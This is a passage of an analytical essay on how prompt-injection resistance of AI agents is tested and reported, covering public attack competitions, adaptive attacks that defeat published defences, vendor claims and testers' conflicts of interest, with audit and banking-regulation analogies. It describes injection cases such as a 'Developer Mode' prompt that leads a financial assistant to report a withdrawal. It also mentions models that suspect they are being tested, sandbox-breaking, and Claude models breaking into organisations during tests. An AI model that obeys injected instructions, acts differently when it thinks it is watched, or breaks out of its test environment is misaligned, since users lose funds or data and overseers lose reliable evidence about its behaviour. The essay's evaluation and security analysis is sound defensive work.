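A model can also become harder to attack by doing less, so Wallace and colleagues built tests for over-refusal, in which a model turns down legitimate requests. OpenAI reported in its announcement of their work that normal capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not seem to come from refusing legitimate requests. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for this check. The figures matter because a more resistant model can be less useful, as in He and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, where the more resistant copy completed fewer ordinary tasks. If over-refusal affected 1% of emails, an agent that handles 200 a day would make two mistakes a day, and the manager would notice those long before any improvement in security.

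### What human attackers found

Public competitions let people with no stake in the agents doing well test them. In 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents from ten leading AI developers. Zou, one of the organisers, said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that participants successfully attacked every agent and caused 60,000 policy violations, about one for every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. The violations could be serious, such as posting passwords on social media or erasing a user's home directory.

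Gray Swan's later competition, on indirect injection, produced a similar overall attack success rate of roughly 3%. This doesn't mean agents were no more secure than before, because the two competitions used different models and scenarios, and most attacks in the later one also had to stay hidden from the user.

Dziemian and colleagues calculated the 3% success rate in an unusual way, by counting about 204,000 unjudged attempts as failures. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of about 272,000 attempts. About 13% of the submitted attacks succeeded. Counting the rest as failures is reasonable, since participants were competing for $40,000 in prizes and would usually have submitted an attack that seemed to work, but a few successes may have gone unnoticed.

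For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end of the competition. This shows that attackers could keep producing attacks that worked, but not that they kept discovering new kinds of weakness. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so attackers could have added successes by slightly rewording attacks that exploited the same few weaknesses.

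Attackers also found templates that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A criminal could develop such an attack on a free model, then use it on a commercial agent.

The competition also gives indirect evidence that security training matters. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, was the easiest to break. If resistance doesn't come automatically with general ability, developers probably have to work on it directly. The comparison is rough because participants chose which models to attack, a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, and most models ran with reasoning switched off.

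### Why a near-zero result can be wrong

Good test results for a defence can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

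Developers had tested these defences largely against fixed attacks. Suppose the office agent's provider adds a filter that blocks any email telling the assistant to ignore its instructions. The provider tests it on 1,000 old attacks, nearly all of which contain some version of that phrase, and almost none get through. The polite note from the firm's accountant still gets through because it contains no such phrase. The provider was wrong to treat the filter's success against old attacks as evidence that it would stop new ones.

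A developer has to choose a defence first, and an attacker can then study it and look for whatever it misses. Once the defence appears to work, the developer has little reason to spend weeks trying to break it, while a criminal who expects to make money from an attack has a reason to.

Milad Nasr later co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, which cites these findings as a reason to train with an attacker that adapts. OpenAI continued to publish results from fixed tests for a while. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the versions released in August, reports a perfect score for Sol against known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. GPT-5.5 Instant had also scored 100% at first. The version of Sol released in July had failed on almost 4% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks. By September, OpenAI had dropped the connector test because recent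 models scored too high for the results to be useful.

The replicated competition avoids the main fault of a fixed test because GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned GPT-Red's patterns of attack. OpenAI used a better design for some of its jailbreak tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Astra's September system card, an attacker that had produced no training data wrote half the prompts in each fixed test. OpenAI also used unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over several turns, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

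### Results for newer models

GPT-6 Astra is also one of the few models with injection test results from both its provider and an outside tester. On OpenAI's test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

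Astra was harder to attack on both tests, but the size of the improvement differed. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% on OpenAI's test, a factor of 18, but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap arises because Gray Swan's results count 15 attempts together. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still only a factor of 3.5. A model trained against GPT-Red will probably look better on a test built with GPT-Red than on one built from human attacks.

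An earlier comparison was much less flattering to OpenAI. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced these results from what appears to be another edition of Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
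| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 against attacks that people wrote, even though it had trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. Gains on OpenAI's own tests may therefore not carry over to human-written attacks. The result doesn't show that the approach as a whole had no effect, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

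The two companies' figures even rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. Sol had the highest failure rate of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests but was the most resistant in the comparison that Schneier quotes.

The firm also cannot add Astra's 8.5% to the table and conclude that Astra is four times easier to attack than Opus 5. Sol's result was 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an even larger difference for Opus 4.5. On an older Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, single attempts against it succeeded 4.7% of the time, nearly ten times the 0.5% rate in the public competition. The success rate reached 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

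Anthropic's models have improved on outside tests over several releases. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 had beaten it by the end of July. In its agentic safety tests of Opus 5, across coding, computer use and browsing, Anthropic also saw the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in Fable 5.1. These repeated gains are stronger evidence of progress than any one figure, though Anthropic made many other changes between releases.

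Defences outside the model also help, but they often fail to stop a persistent attacker. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in one particularly vulnerable setting, where 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Even the Gray Swan benchmarks replay fixed attacks. They are better than most fixed tests because people recently used these attacks against real models and each competition supplies new ones. However, Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so developers may have trained later models on similar attacks. Models often do worse when attackers can adapt. For example, Google's teams of attacking agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios when it was tested without its outer defences.

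Progress can also reverse, as when GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, was at first easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. thezvi argues that even unchanged scores on safety tests are worrying, because tests become more misleading as models improve. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often suspected they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

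### From lower success rates to less harm

The measured rates have fallen, probably in part because of training on attacks. These test results can't show whether fewer people have come to harm. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attacks in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in live use.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how many are attempted. If attacks on agents rose by 32% over the winter of 2025–26, as malicious injections on the public web did, the success rate would have had to fall by about 24% to keep the number of successes level. Each success may also do more damage, because users are connecting agents to more accounts. On the other hand, some criminals may give up when attacks rarely work. Others may switch to a competitor's weaker agent, which would make the provider's customers safer but might not make the public as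 a whole any safer.

Individual incidents aren't enough to tell us whether provider-run testing has made agents more secure. Zenity Labs' takeover of the Atlas browser proves that OpenAI's earlier retraining left at least one serious weakness, but we can't tell from it how many thefts the retraining prevented.

OpenAI has run tests that come somewhat closer to measuring harm. Models worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. In the September system card, OpenAI reports such outcomes in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

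Some of this improvement didn't require retraining. When OpenAI added written instructions about when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. The instructions made much less difference to Astra, whose rate fell to 3.0% and whose data leaks stayed between 4% and 5%. These tests measured the models' own mistakes, but most of the harm in the office agent's case would come from somebody trying to cause it.

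A provider could measure the effect on harm more directly by giving a retrained model to a random half of its customers a few months before the rest, then comparing confirmed thefts in the two groups. The random choice would rule out other explanations, such as more careful firms updating sooner. None of the results above comes from such a comparison.

Such a trial would need to be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the provider has 20,000 customers and gives half of them the new model, and that one firm in 1,000 would have a file stolen during the trial with the old model. If retraining halves the risk, there should be about ten thefts in the old-model group and five in the new-model group. But even if retraining had no effect, 15 thefts would be split at least that unevenly by chance about 30% of the time. The trial would need many more firms, or much more time, to show whether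 retraining worked.

Counting customers' complaints would miss many thefts, because a successful attack may still leave the office manager with a normal-looking summary. The provider would need to search both groups' records in the same way for files sent to strange addresses, and customers would have to agree to the search.

A smaller and quicker trial could use harmless attacks instead of waiting for real ones. With a firm's permission, the provider could send its mailbox an email that tries to make the agent forward a file containing only a unique code, as companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. If 10,000 firms in each group received one and the attack worked 2% of the time on the old model and 1% on the new one, the provider would see about 200 successes against 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The trial would also test the agents under the firms'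 own settings, including any confirmation boxes that managers had turned off.

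## Who gains from which test result

A provider that ran this trial would have to decide whether to publish it. If the retrained model disclosed the file half as often as the old one, publishing the result would be good advertising. If both models disclosed it equally often, the engineers would learn something useful, but the sales staff would have no reason to tell customers. Other testers also gain more from some results than from others.

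### What each tester hopes to report

The office agent's provider gains from a low published attack success rate, because firms choosing an agent may compare it with rivals' rates. Internally, the provider's engineers want their automated attacker to succeed, because an attack they find themselves may take an afternoon to deal with, while one that a criminal finds could drive customers away. A provider can therefore test hard and honestly all year and still be selective about what it publishes.

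A security vendor gains from alarming results, particularly if it also sells protection against the attacks it reports. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) appeared in the week the company announced a new version of its security product, Prisma AIRS. It describes a test in which an automated attacker told a financial assistant to activate "Developer Mode" and withdraw $900 from a customer's wallet as a speed test. The assistant replied that it had done so. Palo Alto Networks takes the transaction ID in that reply as confirmation that real money moved, though an assistant connected to a test account could give the same reply. The company doesn't say how many other prompts its attacker tried or how often they failed.

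Palo Alto Networks links each finding to a setting in Prisma AIRS. This is convenient for customers who already own the product, and it speeds up repairs. It also gives Palo Alto Networks a reason to look for weaknesses that its product can fix. The office agent's biggest weakness may be that it can open every file on the shared drive, which the firm could fix for free by narrowing the agent's permissions.

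A firm paid to test a provider's agents wants the provider to hire it again, so it probably benefits most from a report with enough findings to justify the fee and none that would badly embarrass the client. Several large clients may also share one tester. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the Israeli startup Irregular as the outside testing firm in the "rogue AI" incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic reviewed its incidents with Irregular, so the tester helped investigate tests it had taken part in. Anthropic also said it was planning an independent review with METR.

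A paid tester can lose its reputation if it passes an agent that criminals break into a month later. This gives the tester a good reason to be strict, but only if the public would find out who did the testing.

Outsiders who test without a contract gain attention, and sometimes a bounty, by breaking into a well-known product. Zenity Labs, for example, presented its takeover of Atlas and four rival browser agents at a major security conference. Failed attacks attract less attention, so we hear about uninvited tests mainly when they succeed, and we can't calculate a success rate from them.

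### The case for letting providers test their own agents

Providers have good reasons to do their own red-teaming, but most of these are stronger reasons for them to find flaws than for readers to trust the results they publish.

A provider's team can see things that outsiders usually can't. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas, for example, could read the agent's reasoning. This access is a strong reason to have the provider look for flaws, but it adds little to the case for publishing the results, because readers can't repeat a test that depends on private records.

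The provider can also share its access with outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations would assess the company's models and safeguards. Depending on the task, they can use source code, training data and unreleased models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

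Providers can also quickly fix the flaws they find. The office agent's provider changed the harness the same afternoon it confirmed the accountant's note. An outside researcher would have had to write to the company and wait. Speed is a good reason for the provider to look for flaws itself, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret from other companies, whose agents may have the same ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, and ran them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model.

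If a provider published such an attack before its rivals had fixed the weakness, criminals might be the first to benefit. This is a good reason for secrecy. Security researchers usually handle the risk by telling the software's maker about a flaw privately, then publishing it after a deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline for flaws it reports to others from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the 30-day limit takes effect in 2027, and that Anthropic is shortening the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

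The need for secrecy is a reason to find flaws privately and publish them late, but a much weaker reason to withhold a success rate, because a criminal learns little from knowing that 4% of attack emails worked. It is also hard to say when secrecy about a prompt injection should end, because a provider could say for years that the flaw isn't fully fixed.

A provider also suffers from its own failures, which gives it a strong reason to find flaws early. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic paused some of its testing and moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro. But this incentive is weaker than the public would want, because the provider doesn't bear the whole loss. If someone steals the small firm's file of bank details, the firm's customers may lose their savings, while the provider may lose one subscription.

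These costs have a mixed effect on publication, because an honest report can also frighten customers away. Still, providers do sometimes publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins itself, which is evidence of candour, because two of the organisations said they hadn't noticed and Anthropic could perhaps have kept at least those two quiet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But disclosing an incident is different from regularly publishing success rates, and OpenAI published none for Atlas.

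### How a true number can mislead

Nobody has to lie for these interests to affect what the public reads. Suppose the office agent gives up the file in 4% of attacks, and the provider runs five test suites of 100 attacks each. If the attacks are independent, the chance that a given suite shows one success or none is:

0.96^100 + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96^99 ≈ 8.7%

The chance that at least one of the five suites shows a rate of 1% or less is therefore:

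1 − (1 − 0.087)^5 ≈ 37%

Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 4% of the time, and its provider runs five suites of 100 attacks each. If one suite shows a success rate of 1% or less and the provider publishes only that suite, every number in its announcement will be true, but the chance of a rate that low across all 500 attacks is below one in 10,000. A vendor could instead publish only a suite with a high rate, since there is a 43% chance that at least one of the five shows 7% or more.

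Whoever picks the suite may not intend to mislead anyone. The team probably wrote each suite for a slightly different purpose, and it's easy to find a reason to consider the one with the best result the most realistic.

Several small choices can have the same effect. Suppose the provider makes 1,000 attacks, 800 by email and 200 by calendar invitation, and 20 of each kind succeed. The overall rate is 4%. Few customers have connected a calendar, so the provider leaves invitations out of its threat model, and the rate falls to 2.5%. The judge checks only for attachments and misses eight cases in which the agent typed the account numbers into a message, so the rate falls to 1.5%. Engineers then block the exact wording of four of the 12 remaining attacks and rerun the test. If nothing else changes, the provider announces a rate of 1%. A vendor that tested only calendar invitations could just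 as truthfully report a rate of 10% for the original agent.

Even without these choices, a result can mislead because of when it is published. Suppose the provider runs 100 new attacks every week on an agent whose true failure rate stays at 4%. The chance that at least one weekly result in eight weeks will be 1% or lower is 52%. If a team keeps adjusting the agent until the number looks good and then publishes it, the low number may be due to chance rather than to the adjustments.

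Readers can't easily correct for unpublished results. If an announcement gives a single success rate, they can't tell whether the company ran one test or 50. Companies can also have good reasons to drop a test, as OpenAI did when its connector test became too easy. OpenAI has published unflattering numbers too, such as GPT-5.6's results against attacks kept out of its training, but the 0.05% for direct injections is much easier to use in advertising.

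### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Interests can also affect the tools other people use for testing. Promptfoo is a program that automatically attacks a customer's AI application, records which attacks work and refines them. Ian Webster started it as a side project while leading the language-model engineering team at the chat company Discord, and later built a company around it with Michael D'Angelo. Its code is open source, so anyone can read and change it, and it works with models from many competing developers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that, according to Promptfoo's website, the tool's users included teams at Anthropic and Google.

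On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running agents. Neither side disclosed the price. OpenAI promised to continue developing the open-source version. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo also promised to keep supporting a range of providers and models. They argued they could catch weaknesses earlier by working inside OpenAI, close to the models and the systems that run them. By then, more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, and 130,000 were using it each month.

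TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, compared the purchase with two older conflicts of interest. More than half of the fees that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were for work other than auditing. Credit rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and many of their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were too high. TinyFish argues that in both cases commercial interests gradually changed what people examined, without anyone having to act in bad faith. A user on Hacker News worried that security testing might become automatic for models hosted by OpenAI while teams using Claude or Gemini lost their independent tool.

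The comparison with Andersen is imperfect because investors relied on Andersen's opinion, whereas Promptfoo's users run the tests themselves, on their own computers, and can read the code. If OpenAI quietly made the tests easier for its own models, one of the project's more than 200 contributors might well notice. They would be much less likely to notice if nobody at OpenAI had written an attack on which its models do badly.

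Critics also object to the model that grades the tests. TinyFish, also commenting on the purchase, pointed out that the default red-team grader runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that nobody had announced a formal separation between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial product. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the default model for its general-purpose grader depends on which companies' access keys the user has, and is GPT-5 for a user with an OpenAI key. This weakens the objection, but many users probably never change the default. A company comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's should try more than one grader.

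TinyFish also makes what is probably the best argument for the purchase. Most teams skip red-teaming because it happens outside the software they use to build agents. If testing comes with the platform, teams will do more of it, which will help find flaws no matter who owns the tool.

OpenAI seems to have kept its main promises so far. In April, Promptfoo said on its project page that it was now part of OpenAI and that its code was still available under the same licence. It still offered side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

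In June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its hosted testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the shutdown was scheduled for 30 November. The switch may make some customers less dependent on OpenAI, because a Promptfoo test is a file they can keep with their own code and run against other companies' models, whereas Evals ran on OpenAI's platform.

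The move also creates a more ordinary risk, because customers following OpenAI's guide have to rebuild each test by hand. OpenAI advises them to check any language-model judge before relying on it. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) warns that developers may not notice that a test never ran, especially if their release pipeline still approves the new version.

### Who owns the other testing firms

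Some buyers may want a tester that doesn't belong to a model developer. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a market analysis, argues that Promptfoo still works with rival models but may lose the trust of companies that use several of them. It predicts that some of these companies will turn to Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security.

Larger companies that sell security products have been buying such firms as well. Cisco announced a deal for Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks did the same for Protect AI, Check Point for Lakera, F5 for CalypsoAI and Zscaler for SPLX.

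A testing firm owned by a security company has less reason than Promptfoo to favour OpenAI's models, but it has a commercial reason to find problems that its owner's products can fix. Testing and fixing can be hard to separate even within one product. Promptfoo, for example, can turn the weaknesses it finds into rules that block similar attacks on the live application, according to Sacra. Customers get a faster fix this way, but they rely on the same seller to find the problems and to fix them.

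### Gray Swan's competition and its sponsors

AI developers helped to sponsor Gray Swan's late-2025 competition and to write the paper about it, although the competition looks more independent than a provider's own test because members of the public wrote the attacks. According to the paper, Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The British and American government institutes gave feedback on the scoring and the scenarios.

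The organisers took precautions against bias. Each participant saw the models under random names, which made it harder to go easy on one company's model or concentrate on another's. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges, a program and a language model. The two government institutes have the complete data, so bodies that don't sell models can check the results.

Favouritism towards the sponsors does not easily explain the ranking. Amazon and Meta also collaborated on the scenarios, yet their models were among the more vulnerable. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on every compatible model, 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and only 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. xAI had no co-author on the paper, but its Grok 4 was among the more resistant models.

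The sponsors could still have influenced the results earlier, through the choice of scenarios. A developer that helps design a test knows what to expect, and it may suggest the dangers it has already worked on because those are the ones it understands. The paper's statement of contributions does not list Anthropic's suggestions. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole test from public data, because Gray Swan published only the software and 95 of the attacks, though it offers to run the full set for others on request.

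OpenAI (2024) announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, one of the paper's two senior authors, had joined its board of directors. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* names Kolter as a director of the Foundation and chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across both organisations. He is also a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, and Fortune (2025) reports that he may attend all of its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI Group, of which it owned 26% after the restructuring.

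Kolter sits on an OpenAI board but is not a voting director of the company that sells the models. The paper's author list gives his affiliation as Gray Swan and doesn't mention OpenAI. His OpenAI role is public, but a reader comparing GPT-5 with Claude would have to know to look for it.

The OpenAI Foundation was more explicit about a similar overlap when it appointed Paul Christiano, an adviser at the US government's CAISI, to the same board. It said that in his CAISI role, Christiano would take no part in matters related to OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

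It isn't obvious which result Kolter's position would favour. OpenAI's models did not come first, and the chair of its safety committee may want the harshest available test of them, because the committee needs to know their weaknesses.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In early October 2026, the startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which works on cyber operations for the government and the military. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. The target was a company's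 office software rather than an AI agent, but each side's interests were much the same as in a test of an agent.

The test was only partly uninvited, because Anthropic has a bug bounty programme and Cathedral reported the break-in through it.

According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Cathedral presented the break-in as evidence that weaknesses in ordinary business software can expose even technologically advanced organisations. It said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

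Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

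Each company had a lot to gain from its own version. Cathedral was a few months old and had raised $160 million. Three federal agencies had recently given it cybersecurity contracts. Its report circulated within the government, where an unnamed senior official concluded that Chinese organisations could probably break in as well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have worked better with outside software suppliers.

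Anthropic and Cathedral agree that Cathedral got in through other suppliers' software and reached internal systems. We can be fairly confident of this because Anthropic confirmed it against its own interest. Anthropic also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The companies disagree about how much the break-in matters and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Stamos's opinion gives some support to Cathedral's view of how much it matters. To settle whether Cathedral followed the rules, someone would have to compare its disclosures with records of what its agents did, and outsiders can't see those records.

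### How much a conflict of interest should count

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a result, but doesn't show that the result is false. TinyFish, for instance, gives no example of a Promptfoo test that OpenAI has changed in its own favour. To show that a result is false, a critic would need evidence about the test itself, such as a repeat of the test that gives a very different rate, or a record of successful attacks that the tester left out.

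Even without such evidence, a reader can allow for the chance that a tester chose the best result. Suppose the small firm thinks the office agent is equally likely to fail in 1% of attacks or in 4%. The provider then announces that at most one attack in a suite of 100 succeeded.

If the provider ran only that suite, the chance of such a result would be about 74% for the better agent and 8.7% for the worse one. The firm should now be about 89% confident that it has the better agent:

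0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.087) ≈ 89%

If the provider ran five suites and published the best, the result would be almost certain for the better agent and 37% likely for the worse one. The firm's confidence should then be lower:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.37) ≈ 73%

The published result is still useful evidence in the second case, since it raises the firm's confidence from 50% to 73%. But the firm can't tell whether 73% or 89% is the right figure unless it knows how many suites the provider ran.

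## What independent verification would require

The small firm would have to guess less if someone other than the provider had run the tests and counted all of them. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee that, because a tester who wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

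Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

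Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed these rules. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Each of those plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

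The colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported fewer legal readings where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

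About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power unless it was far over the limit.

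Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency.

### From factories to agents

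A provider that chooses its tester, pays it and decides whether to renew its contract is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old rules. Random assignment, a fixed fee and a second measurement could all work for testing agents. Surprise also matters, because a provider that knows the test date could turn on a stricter filter for the day. Plants in both groups knew when their auditors were coming and could have done the same with their pollution controls.

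A back-check of red-teaming has to use new attacks. Repeating the original measurement works for a factory because its emissions don't depend on the auditor, but an attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester tries. Suppose a lenient tester sends the office agent 1,000 old attack emails and reports that none worked. A second tester who repeats those emails will get the same answer, confirming that the count was honest without revealing that the test was weak.

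AI developers also have less incentive than the Gujarat plants to fix the problems that testing finds. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that sometimes closed plants, but no law limits how often an agent may obey instructions in a stranger's email. The plants were also legally required to submit audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers mostly take part in outside assessments voluntarily, so a tester who upsets one may lose access to its next model.

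### When European banks must use outsiders

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, requires some test attacks by outsiders. All but the smallest firms must also test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. They may use their own staff for these annual tests if they prevent conflicts of interest.

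Firms that the authorities select for their importance and risk must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. The tests take place at least every three years unless the authority sets a different interval. A firm that uses its own testers needs the authority's approval, must get its research on likely attackers from an outside provider, and must use external testers for every third test. At the usual minimum pace, outsiders might therefore attack it only once in nine years. Banks that EU rules class as significant must always use external testers.

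The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) counts a team that mixes insiders and outsiders as internal. Under the regulation, the active attack should last at least 12 weeks, and most staff must not know about it, because defenders who expect a test are more alert than usual.

Under DORA, the bank hires and pays its testers, as the Gujarat plants did. But the authority has a say in the choice of testers and must approve the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to choose lenient ones. The authority then certifies that the bank carried out the test properly, not that the bank is secure. A summary of the findings goes to the authority, so customers may learn little.

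One provision allows a technology supplier to hire an external tester for a joint test on behalf of several financial firms, with one of the firms in charge, where separate tests might harm the supplier's other customers. A similar joint test would suit the thousands of small firms that rent the office agent, though no law requires one.

### Choosing and fixing the test

An independent verifier has no stake in the result, chooses the tests and can publish the findings. Choosing the tests matters most, because a provider that controls them can leave out attacks through calendar invitations, for example, and even a scrupulous tester will then report a low success rate. The provider should explain how the agent works and may suggest attacks, but the verifier should decide which tests to run. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry partway through, since some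 problems appear only once the work has begun. The verifier should report these findings separately, because including them in the success rate would change the test partway through.

The scenarios must also be new to the provider, or the test may measure only how well the agent has learned them. The company that hosts a model can normally see everything sent to it, so running a secret test even once may reveal it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting marked text in the material, which could later show whether a model had trained on it. The safest course is to retire each scenario after use, but then somebody has to keep writing new ones.

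Before the first trial, the verifier should write down what counts as a success, how many trials to run and how to combine them into a rate. Otherwise either side can keep running trials until the rate suits them, or redefine success afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion, which is what the tester cares about, from the judge, which only approximates it. The criterion has to be sensible as well as exact. In their example, a test could count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure, which would be precise but useless. For the office agent, a reasonable criterion is that the contents of a private file reach an outside address, in any form, without the manager's approval.

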